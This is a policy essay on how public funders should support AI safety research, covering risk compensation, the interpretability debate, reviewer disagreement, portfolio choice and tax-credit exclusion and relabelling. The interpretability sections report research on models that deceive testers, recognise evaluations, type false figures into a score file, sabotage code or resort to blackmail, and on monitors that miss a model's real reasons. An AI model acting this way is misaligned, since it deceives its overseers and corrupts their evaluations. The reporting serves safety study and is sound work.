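In the classic study of risk compensation, published in 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset safety improvements to cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of road safety and other fields found little or no compensation, so his result is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. Drivers may also take years to notice that cars have become safer, so a study that ends too soon would miss any change in how they drive.

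Some of the strongest evidence comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, which Sobel and Nesbit studied in 2007 and Pope and Tollison in 2010. Going slightly faster noticeably improves a racing driver's chance of winning, while it gets an ordinary driver to their destination a minute earlier. That difference fits the theory, and AI developers' incentives are more like the racing driver's. But AI developers impose most of the risk on other people and have much less experience to judge it by than a racing driver, who risks his own life on a track he has driven many times.

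*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or drew. The researchers varied the private cost of taking risks to test whether people responded to that cost, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. This supports the assumption that competitive position matters, but it is weak evidence about companies because the players risked only their own payoffs and had no boards, regulators or customers.

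For AI itself, the evidence consists of a few episodes. According to a company filing that Gan cites, Anthropic has held models back, or offered them to fewer people at first, to give its safety measures time to catch up. So at least one developer holds back, as the theory requires. The theory also requires safety measures to allow earlier releases, and the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 let Anthropic release that model sooner.

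Nobody has shown that the earlier release raised the total risk, and the release may have lowered it, since the filter blocked nearly all the biology questions that worried the company. Training on human preferences may also have led to earlier releases by making companies comfortable with releasing stronger chatbots, but this is conjecture. The evidence shows that safeguards affect release dates, but it is far too thin to estimate how much of the safeguards' benefit developers offset by moving faster or taking more risks.

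### What a funder can do about it

A funder without a measured figure for compensation can still calculate how much of it would make support not worthwhile. The £15 million deployment credit in the earlier example would bring a benefit of £50 million if the method worked, and its break-even probability was 42 per cent. If developers offset 30 per cent of the benefit, the benefit falls to £35 million and the break-even probability rises to 56 per cent. If they offset 70 per cent or more, the credit isn't worthwhile even if the method is certain to work. A funder that is 90 per cent sure the method works can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty about compensation than one that is 50 per cent sure.

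The recipient matters because developers can move money and computing between teams. If a company would have paid for the safety work anyway, a subsidy frees its own money for capability research. Poor additionality can therefore speed up a race as well as waste public funds. Universities and specialist safety groups are safer recipients because they aren't racing to build the strongest model, but their results can still change what developers do. If a company uses an interpretability tool and concludes that its unreleased model is harmless, it could release the model sooner, regardless of who funded the tool. The mathematicians' proof for a power grid controller carries less of this risk because it protects the grid without making any AI model easier to release.

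Funders also have to decide whether rival developers should get the results. Publishing a safeguard for systems already in use is usually sensible, since every developer can adopt it and none gains a lead. A safeguard that would let companies release something they are now withholding needs more thought, and one option is to give it to the leading developer first. *Information in risky technology races* suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader under some assumptions about who might cause a disaster, but warns against relying too heavily on any single model.

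In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. A funder that requires some open publication therefore shouldn't expect a similar slowdown.

Funding conditions that limit developers' pace address the problem most directly, but small grants won't persuade companies to accept them. No leading company would slow down for the Alignment Project's average award of £450,000, though a large tax credit or government contract might persuade one. Audits alone wouldn't be enough. Six companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan's laboratories race just as hard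 with it as without it.

A government could offer a safety credit only once all the leading developers have accepted the same limit, so that no company falls behind its rivals by agreeing. It would need advice on competition law first, since competitors would be coordinating their research. A simpler condition would build on the risk framework in the 2025 American tax proposal, in which a company states what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The credit could require the company to stop at that threshold until outside evaluators confirm that its safeguards work on the stronger model.

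## Choosing when experts disagree: the case of interpretability

A funder can attach sensible conditions to its money and still back a method that doesn't work. It can use the break-even probability to judge how confident it needs to be, but if its advisers put a method's chance of success anywhere from 5 to 60 per cent, it also has to decide whose estimate to rely on. Interpretability is a good case study because leading researchers published contradictory advice about it between March and May 2025. That July, the US government's AI Action Plan called for investment in the field and recommended that DARPA, the defence research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It did not specify which kind of interpretability to fund.

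### How researchers read a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study activations, the long lists of numbers that a model's layers produce as it processes text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which parts of the network do each job and to trace the steps between them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model, a pattern for "Dallas" sets off one for "Texas", which together with "capital" sets off one for "Austin".

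Finding such patterns is hard because models store more concepts than they have neurons, so a typical neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, that researchers hope stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the f's at zero, so that a person can read the few that remain. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

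A linear probe is much simpler. Researchers take labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the harmful ones. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which might reveal something unexpected, a probe finds only what researchers chose to look for.

### The dispute in 2025

Amodei argued in April 2025 that developers urgently need something like an MRI scanner for AI. A deceptive model can tell its testers what they want to hear, so its answers are poor evidence about its aims. He bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also expected that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, the systems it is meant to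 check could arrive years before interpretability is reliable. Amodei concludes that the research should move faster and that any American lead over China should be used to gain time, but a funder could equally decide to back methods that will be ready sooner.

Hendrycks, who helped design the 15-question form for safety papers, and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They argue that compressing a leading model's terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can work with, perhaps a paragraph, would discard the unusual cases, where many dangers lie.

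Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2020, researchers found that a popular method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a model gave almost the same output after some of the model's layers were set to random values. In 2021, a neuron in a language model that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence was found to respond to quite different kinds in another dataset. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months studying how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the resulting explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should scale down the mechanistic approach and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons and doesn't try to explain each part.

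The best evidence for their case came from people who had worked on sparse autoencoders themselves. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a small chat model. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some of which used jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected the autoencoder's features to work better on the new examples, because a detector that uses a few real concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

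The probes were nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on the new ones, and further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result on other tasks, where simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders. The two groups overlap, so the findings aren't fully independent.

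In DeepMind's comparison, a probe, which is a simple way of reading a model's internal activity, outperformed a more elaborate way of doing so. An official who concludes from this result that "interpretability doesn't work" has misread it, because both methods read the model's internals. Anthropic's first-stage filter for weapons requests, which takes little compute, is also a probe.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, took a middle position in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now thought no existing research, on either models' internals or their behaviour, would produce them for superintelligent systems. Researchers can find evidence of deception, but they can't prove there is none unless they know they have missed nothing. He still wanted funding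 for interpretability, because even an unreliable method helps if it makes different mistakes from other methods.

By the end of the year his team had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the team's new rule of judging each project by a task with a measurable result. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on the company's existing tests but had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with that recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders worked no better for this than a pattern found by a simpler method.

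### The strongest results of 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) gave supporters of interpretability their best result so far. For each word in a model's vocabulary, its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to output that word later. Researchers can then see which words' patterns are active while the model is outputting something else.

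Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes tests of whether these patterns affect the model's reasoning. In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

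The safety results are promising but easier to question. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" became active as the model typed false figures into a score file. An auditor who read the file could have caught that without the lens, which mainly added evidence about intent. In another case, Anthropic had trained a model to sabotage code, and words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active even when its answer looked unremarkable. That is much closer to what a funder wants, because the lens revealed something that reading the answer would not. But the researchers already knew about the sabotage training when they used the lens.

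Anthropic published outside reviews alongside the paper. In his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda reports that he reproduced the core findings on an open model from another company. He expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but also to produce many false positives and to be no help in some investigations. He also doubts one of the more striking experiments, in which a model sometimes resorted to blackmail after researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested, because they may only have made the model less likely to write certain words, which would itself affect its behavior.

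On the other side, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but the same test can't be run on a real model because nobody has a list of its true features. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a different tool. A funder that asks its advisers to score "interpretability" as a whole will get an average of opinions about different tools.

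### What a test could settle

The advisers' disagreements are partly about facts, partly about forecasts, and partly about the value of a method that only half works.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help a funder |
|---|---|---|
| Do mechanistic tools find faults that simpler methods miss? | Fact | A blind contest |
| Will they become reliable before very powerful AI arrives? | Forecast | Dated predictions with a clear pass mark |
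| Is a tool that catches some faults worth paying for? | Value | A decision about what the tool will be used for |

Existing contests don't show whether interpretability tools help investigators find faults they would otherwise miss. Amodei describes one in which several teams found a planted fault and some of them made good use of the tools, but that doesn't show they would have failed without them. A better contest could use 100 copies of a current model, each with a different hidden fault, mixed with 100 copies without faults so that false alarms count too. One group of investigators would have only the models' answers and written reasoning. A second would also have probes, and a third would have mechanistic tools as well. Every group would get the same number of hours, and nobody who built the tools would know the faults.

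The contest needs enough faults for its result to persuade even people who are reluctant to accept it. If the third group found 60 of 100 faults and the second found 40, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about once in 200 contests. With only 40 faults, the same proportions would be 24 and 16, and luck would produce a gap that wide about seven times in 100.

A clear win for the third group, on a large model and in the same number of working hours, would contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". If the third group did no better in 2027, Anthropic's target year, Amodei would have good reason to doubt his forecast. He and the funder should agree now on what detecting "most model problems" means, for example finding at least half of the planted faults while raising false alarms on no more than 5 per cent of sound models.

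Nanda's claim is harder to test. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than one fault in 1,000, researchers would have to plant about 3,000 faults and have the detector find every one. Even that would cover only the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. A funder shouldn't make support depend on a result that nobody could produce in practice. But it can test his more useful claim, that interpretability makes different mistakes from other methods, by recording which faults each group found.

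Forecasts are different, because no experiment today can show what researchers will discover by 2032. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a poor record lowers the odds of future success, but the J-lens appeared a year after they wrote. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that undirected research sometimes produces the largest breakthroughs, and reports that the team disagrees about how much of it to do. One critic commented beneath the article that Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance what their work would be good for. That is true, but many people with equally vague plans discovered nothing, and a funder has to judge applications before it knows which ones will lead to discoveries.

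The parties disagree less about the value of partial success than their titles suggest. Amodei says that each advance helps, and Nanda wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. Even Hendrycks and Hiscott don't ask researchers to stop. None of them gives a funder reason to reject a university's £1 million proposal automatically. They disagree about how much of the total budget the field should get and which tools deserve the money.

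### How well reviewers and experts agree

A 2018 experiment led by Elizabeth Pier shows how little agreement a funder can expect. In it, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than ratings of two different applications. NIH eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing applications that were all good. Across a wider range of quality, scores do help predict results. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better scores produced more publications and citations.

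Surveys of experts are better for comparing fields than for comparing individual funding bids. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, in which O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 specialists how important and tractable they considered 105 research areas. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The specialists tended to prefer practical testing and monitoring to theory.

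A funder could use that ranking to notice a field it has overlooked, but shouldn't allocate money by rank. Suppose ten people rate each of two areas on a five-point scale, and individual ratings typically differ from the average by one point. The gap between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.45 points, enough to move an area many places in a list of 105. The specialists may also favour their own fields. And a ranking of importance doesn't account for what companies already fund, so public money might add more to a lower-ranked area.

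### Turning opinions into a decision

The simplest rule is to average reviewers' scores and fund from the top. The table shows how it treats three invented interpretability proposals.

| Proposal | Five reviewers' scores out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blind contest between tools | 7, 7, 6, 7, 5 | 6.4 |
| More efficient sparse autoencoders | 6, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 6.2 |
| New theory of how networks compute | 10, 9, 3, 2, 2 | 5.2 |

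Averaging experts' estimates favours proposals that nobody dislikes and gives power to whoever chooses the panel. Suppose that supporters of a programme think it has a 60 per cent chance of success, sceptics think 5 per cent, and the funder requires an average of at least 30 per cent. A panel of two supporters and two sceptics averages 32.5 per cent and approves the programme. If one more sceptic joins, the average falls to 27 per cent and the panel rejects the programme, although nobody has learned anything new about the method.

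Some funders instead let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the others dislike, often by giving each reviewer one "golden ticket". That rule would fund the new theory. It suits small research grants, where the funder can lose only the grant. It is a bad way to decide who gets a credit for deploying a safeguard, because the sceptics may have given low scores to warn that the safeguard offers false assurance, and one enthusiast shouldn't be able to overrule them.

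Drawing lots makes sense when reviewers can tell sound proposals from unsound ones but can't rank the sound ones. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has chosen some of its exploratory grants this way since 2013. Suppose four reviewers score each proposal, and their scores typically miss its true quality by 1.5 points. If one proposal is two points better than another, their average scores will rank the two correctly about 97 per cent of the time. If it is only half a point better, they will do so about 68 per cent of the time. That is still better than a coin toss, so a lottery is a little less accurate, but it takes less work and leaves less room for favouritism.

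A lottery would also let funders of disputed methods measure additionality, the difference their grants make, more directly than most other arrangements would. When AISI chose 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals for the Alignment Project, it could have funded the 40 best outright and drawn the other 20 at random from the next 40. The 20 winners and 20 losers would have been alike on average, so any later difference in their work would be evidence of what the grants achieved. Forty teams are too few to detect a small effect, but AISI could combine the results of several rounds.

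### Spreading money over methods that fail differently

The first three rules apply to proposals one at a time. A funder with several grants to award should also consider how they fit together. Nanda told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that safety needs "a portfolio of different things". The benefit of funding several methods depends on whether they fail for the same reasons.

Suppose that two methods each have a 30 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, both fail 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one works. If they always fail together, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 30 per cent. For cases in between, let p be each method's chance and ρ the correlation between their results, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical:

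chance that at least one works = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.3, this is 0.51 − 0.21ρ. A correlation of one half gives about 40 per cent.

The funder can therefore do better with a less promising second method. If that method has only a 20 per cent chance of success but is independent of the first, the chance that at least one works rises to 44 per cent. This is better than adding a second 30 per cent method whose correlation with the first is above one third. A panel that ranks proposals separately would miss this, because it would always prefer the 30 per cent method.

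Spreading the budget can also lower the chance of success if each project needs a certain amount of money to succeed. Suppose a single project with the full budget has a 30 per cent chance. Splitting the budget between two independent projects improves the chance that at least one succeeds only if each has more than about a 16 per cent chance on half the money. This is likely for university interpretability, which Amodei says researchers can often study without huge computing resources. It is less likely for methods that require training a large model from scratch.

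It is hard to tell from proposals' titles whether their methods would fail for the same reason. Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the J-lens all assume that a model represents concepts as patterns that researchers can add and subtract. If the most dangerous plans don't take that form, all three may miss them. The J-lens is also limited to naming concepts that correspond to a single unit in the model's vocabulary. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a different weakness, because that text may leave out the real reasons for what the model does. A funder may therefore do better to support one interpretability project and one monitoring project than two interpretability projects, even if reviewers rate the second interpretability proposal above the monitoring one.

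Developers can also undermine the independence that a funder has paid for. Anthropic trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved less dishonestly in the company's tests, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. This may be real progress, but if developers routinely train models in ways that change what the J-lens shows, a reassuring reading will be weaker evidence of good behaviour. A funder could ask grant holders to keep at least one detection method out of training and use it only for the final check.

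### Reviewers with something to gain

Nearly everyone qualified to judge this dispute has a stake in it. Amodei runs a company that invests in interpretability start-ups and hopes to sell interpretability to customers who need explanations for decisions. Hendrycks promotes representation engineering, a rival approach that he helped develop. Nanda's team benefits if funders accept the priorities it has just adopted. Their arguments may still be right, but funders can use these interests as a rough guide to how much weight to give each one. DeepMind's negative results deserve extra weight because the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had good reason to hope they worked. Nanda's replication of findings from Anthropic, a competitor, also deserves extra weight, although Anthropic chose the reviewers whose comments it published.

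Excluding everyone with a stake in the decision would be a mistake. In a 2017 study, also of NIH panels, Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of the information slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. A funder can keep much of the information by asking specialists who have a stake to answer factual questions in writing, such as whether a proposed test has a fair baseline, and leaving the vote to others. It should also balance the panel before it sees the proposals, because replacing one member can reverse the panel's average judgment.

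Company money raises a more difficult problem, because the AI companies that pay into the Alignment Project may, like its other funders, score applications by their own criteria. Even without bad motives, a company may rate proposals more highly when their methods suit its own models, because it knows more about those methods. The projects most at risk are those whose results could embarrass a donor, such as a blind test of whether a company's own interpretability tools miss planted faults. Hendrycks and Hiscott complain that the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" have driven the attention paid to mechanistic work. They offer no evidence about particular grants, and outsiders can't check without published scores.

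A pooled fund could accept companies' money without letting them choose which projects it supports. Companies could help define broad topics and report whether a project needs access to their systems, while a panel that none of them appoints makes the awards. If companies score applications, the fund should publish how often their scores changed the result. It should also reserve some cash for tests of donors' products, because researchers who rely on a company's credits to examine its model could lose them halfway through.

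## Writing exclusion rules and predicting how developers respond

Reviewers can turn down a weak grant proposal, but nobody reviews a tax credit claim before the company spends the money. A government that doesn't want a tax credit to cover certain work therefore has to write an exclusion rule, which makes a method, an activity or a type of recipient ineligible in advance. Grant programmes also use exclusion rules to save reviewers' time. Developers that lose support change what they do or what they call it, so a rule that seems harmless can reduce research the funder wanted to keep.

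### Five grounds for exclusion

Some rules exclude a topic. *Stem Cell Research Funding*, published in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and ethics, defends the public's freedom to set such rules. It argues that "No one has a right to receive federal funding" and that funding decisions may rest on moral judgements as well as costs and benefits. In AI safety, a topic rule makes most sense when the work itself is dangerous, such as building automated tools for breaking into computers. It is a poor way to express doubts about a whole field. A legislator who had read only the critics of interpretability in 2025 might have excluded all of it, including the low-compute probes that now screen requests to Claude for help with weapons.

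A rule that excludes methods with weak evidence protects people from false assurance, but it would shut out almost every new method if a funder applied it to early research grants. The rule should cover only the kinds of support that need strong evidence, and it should specify what result would end the exclusion.

Rules against capability spillover keep public money from speeding up the dangers it is supposed to reduce. NSF used a mild version, which excluded safety gains that come mainly from better performance. A strict version that banned all spillover would shut out methods with large safety benefits and small side effects. It could also stop research on how to separate safety benefits from spillover, such as attempts to train defensive cyber skills without offensive ones. A total ban also gives applicants a reason to hide spillover, so a limit on measured spillover does less damage.

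Excluding work with a commercial benefit helps funders avoid paying for research that companies have their own reasons to fund. But developers are most likely to adopt methods that also benefit them, so this rule favours research that may never be used. It can also exclude independent evaluations, and start-ups that have a profitable idea but no investors.

Finally, a funder can exclude types of recipient. If leading developers are ineligible for grants, they can't use public money to free their own budgets for capability research. But some work needs a developer's help, such as examining a model before its release. A university could hold the grant for that work while the developer provides free access.

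Rules that make sense separately can leave a funder with very little to support when it combines them. Methods with good evidence tend to be close to a product, so a rule against weak evidence and a rule against commercial benefit together exclude most methods. Of the three example bids, the filter would fail the commercial test and the mathematicians' proof would fail the evidence test. Interpretability may help companies improve their models, so a strict spillover rule would exclude it too, and the official could not award the £1 million to any of the three.

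### The exclusions in the American research credit

The existing federal research credit shows how a list of exclusions can affect AI safety even though nobody wrote it with AI in mind. Under section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, as it stood in 2024, research can qualify if a company experiments to develop a new or better product, process or technique. The improvement must concern function, performance, reliability or quality. Section 41(d)(4) then excludes several activities, including:

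- research after commercial production begins;
- adapting a product for one customer, or copying an existing product;
- market research, routine data collection, and "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control";
- some software that a company develops mainly for its own internal use;
- research outside the United States and its territories;
- research in the social sciences, arts or humanities;
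- research to the extent that somebody else funds it.

The US Internal Revenue Service explains these rules to its examiners in its *Audit techniques guide* (2005). Neither the guide nor the statute mentions testing AI models, so the table is inferred from their general wording.

| A developer's work | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments to make the next model better at coding | Qualifies | Experimentation to improve performance |
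| Inventing a new test for deception | May qualify | Experimentation, if the company links it to a product or to a technique it uses |
| Running an established set of safety tests before each release | Doesn't qualify | Routine testing for quality control |
| Looking for faults in a model already on sale | Doesn't qualify | Debugging after commercial production |
| Studying how users become dependent on a chatbot | Doesn't qualify | Behavioural science |
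| Safety experiments at a London office | Doesn't qualify | Foreign research |

On this reading, the credit covers much of a developer's capability research but leaves out part of its safety testing. Safety work can qualify too, such as experiments to make a model more reliable. The difference comes mainly from timing, because capability teams usually work on the next model, while many safety staff work on the one that people already use. The IRS guide lists debugging among the activities that follow the start of production, but excludes "correction of flaws" from that list. A team that retrains a released model to remove a dangerous behavior may therefore have a better claim to the credit than the team that found the behavior.

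The credit may also favour companies that test their own models. It counts wages for in-house research in full, but only 65 per cent of what a company pays an outside contractor, or 75 per cent of what it pays certain non-profit research consortia. At the 14 per cent rate, an extra $1 million of qualifying research earns $140,000 if employees do it and $91,000 if an independent laboratory does, before counting any effect on later baselines.

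A legislator who borrowed this list for a new safety credit would get mixed results. Leaving out routine tests may be right, because companies already have good reasons to run them. Excluding social science is harder to defend, because companies neglect work with no obvious buyer, such as a study of how chatbots manipulate people.

### Shifting staff to the eligible method

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding only some of a person's tasks can be a mistake. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on things that are hard to measure, like curiosity. When the neglected task matters enough, a flat salary can work better than a bonus for the measured task.

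The same reasoning applies to a developer with two safety methods, A and B. Let x and y be the amounts of work it does on each, V(x) and W(y) what that work is worth to it, and C(x, y) the total cost. If the government pays a subsidy s for each unit of A and nothing for B, the developer does best when

V′(x) + s = ∂C/∂x

W′(y) = ∂C/∂y

The left side of each equation is the gain from one more unit of work, and the right side is its cost. The subsidy doesn't appear in the equation for B, so it can affect work on B only by changing B's cost. If both methods need the same few specialists, more work on A makes B more expensive, and developers do less of it. If the methods share nothing, the amount of work on B stays the same. Work on B can grow if work on A makes B cheaper, for example because both teams can use the same models with planted faults. Before excluding a method, an official should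 therefore find out which people and tools it shares with eligible ones.

Suppose the developer spends $20 million a year on each method, the government offers a 25 per cent credit, and spending on a method is inversely proportional to its net price. This is a slightly stronger response than in the earlier tax credit example. Each dollar of eligible research costs the developer 75 cents, so spending on an eligible method rises to $20 million/0.75, or about $26.7 million. The developer still pays $20 million of that and the public pays the rest.

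| Case | Work on A | Work on B | Public cost | New research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both eligible | $26.7m | $26.7m | $13.3m | $1.00 |
| B excluded, plenty of staff | $26.7m | $20.0m | $6.7m | $1.00 |
| B excluded, half of A's extra staff come from B | $26.7m | $16.7m | $6.7m | $0.50 |
| B excluded, all of A's extra staff come from B | $26.7m | $13.3m | $6.7m | none |
| B excluded, plenty of staff, a quarter of B relabelled | $26.7m | $20.0m | $7.9m | $0.84 |

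When staff are plentiful, excluding B saves the public $6.7 million and forgoes the same amount of research on B. That is worthwhile if B is useless. But if every extra specialist for A comes from B's team, total research stays at $40 million, and the government has spent $6.7 million on moving people from B to A. To justify that, it would have to be fairly sure that A was better, which is rarely possible when experts disagree about both methods.

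In the last row, the developer reports $5 million of its work on B as work on A. Its claim rises from $26.7 million to $31.7 million, and it receives an extra $1.25 million of credit without doing any additional work.

Relabelling can also partly undo the exclusion. If the developer expects to relabel a quarter of its spending on B, each dollar of B costs it about 94 cents, and it will spend $21.3 million on B instead of $20 million. The public then gets more safety research, although the funder may have had good reasons not to want it. If the developer relabels capability research instead, the public gets no safety work for the money.

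### How much companies relabel

The best measurement of relabelling comes from China's InnoCom programme, which gives companies a lower tax rate on all their profits if they spend enough on research and meet some looser conditions. From 2008, a qualifying company paid 15 per cent instead of the standard 25. Small companies had to spend 6 per cent of their sales on research, medium-sized ones 4 per cent and large ones 3 per cent.

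In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the tax records of roughly 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually large numbers of companies reported research spending just above the tax-cut threshold for their size, but companies did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies had their own tax break until 2008 and began to cluster at the 3 per cent threshold only after they lost it. The tax-cut programme was therefore very likely the cause of the clustering.

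Chinese accounts list research as one part of administrative expenses, so Chen and colleagues examined companies' other administrative expenses to find out how much of the increase was real. These fell sharply just where companies crossed the threshold. For large companies the drop equalled 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The researchers then fitted a model of how companies choose between doing research and relabelling other spending as research. They estimated from this model that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled spending on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent at the tenth percentile of companies to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Companies with the fewest worthwhile research opportunities relabelled the most.

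The 24.2 per cent estimate depends on the model, and some companies may have moved money into research or kept better accounts. The main estimates hardly changed when Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine. The programme also partly worked, since the median participating company increased its real research by 16.4 per cent. One of the researchers, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, described the companies as "gaming the system a little bit" in The Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

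### Whether AI developers would do the same

Arbel thinks developers would have little reason to divert a safety subsidy to capabilities work, because they already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities. He argues that designing elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations. In the same article, he accepts that companies can, in principle, game tax credits.

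The Chinese evidence supports his point about the size of the reward. A hypothetical company with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and research spending of 2.5 per cent of sales could reach the 3 per cent threshold by relabelling 5 million yuan as research. It would save 10 million in tax, or two yuan for every yuan relabelled. A 25 per cent credit would pay only 25 cents for every dollar relabelled. Chen and colleagues also simulated an American-style credit of 20 per cent on research above a base amount, and found that companies wouldn't relabel at all if their relabelling costs were the same as under InnoCom.

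A modest credit rate does not prevent relabelling if passing a spending threshold triggers a large payment. Under the 2025 American proposal, a developer whose spending was $1 million short of last year's $40 million could relabel slightly more than $1 million and collect $10 million. Its reward per relabelled dollar would be about five times the Chinese company's.

Relabelling is also simple, because the developer can do the capability research it had planned and report some of it under another heading. If a company spends 100 times as much on capability as on safety, a ratio within the range that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel give, relabelling 1 per cent of its capability spending doubles its safety claim. A developer with $40 million of real safety research would gain $10 million a year. The Chinese companies moved costs between neighbouring categories and, as far as Chen and colleagues could tell,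 didn't falsify their sales, which other records made harder to fake. An AI company might similarly report general chatbot training as "alignment", or ordinary reliability engineering as "robustness".

Concern for reputation deters developers from fraud more than from interpreting the rules generously. Suppose a developer relabels $10 million of spending to claim a $2.5 million credit, and there is a 5 per cent chance that officials find out and take the credit back. The developer gains about $2.4 million on average, so the attempt is unprofitable only if being caught would also cost it more than $47.5 million in reputational damage. Proven fraud could easily cost a large developer that much, but a disagreement over whether one training run counted as alignment probably wouldn't.

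The risk of detection matters as much as the rate. Chen and colleagues note that a credit open to every company spreads inspectors thinly, which makes relabelling easier. They calculated the ratio of tax given up to extra genuine research as 0.15 for the American-style credit without relabelling and 2.5 for InnoCom. When they made relabelling so easy that companies again relabelled about 24 per cent, the credit's ratio rose to 4.13, worse than InnoCom's. An AI safety credit would have only a few large claimants, so inspectors could examine each closely, but they would need to understand the research.

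Documentation alone won't settle whether a company is safetywashing, because the company writes it, often with professional help. The 2025 draft of the safety credit relied on detailed documentation, the tax service's experience with research claims, and emerging industry benchmarks to detect safetywashing, according to the summary in Arbel (2025), *TAX LEVERS FOR A SAFER AI FUTURE*. *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape*, by Wanchoo and Humphries (2026), two tax advisers at the accounting firm KPMG, suggests that software companies might treat a bug as a failed experiment. A report titled "Bug: Page crashes" could become "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock".

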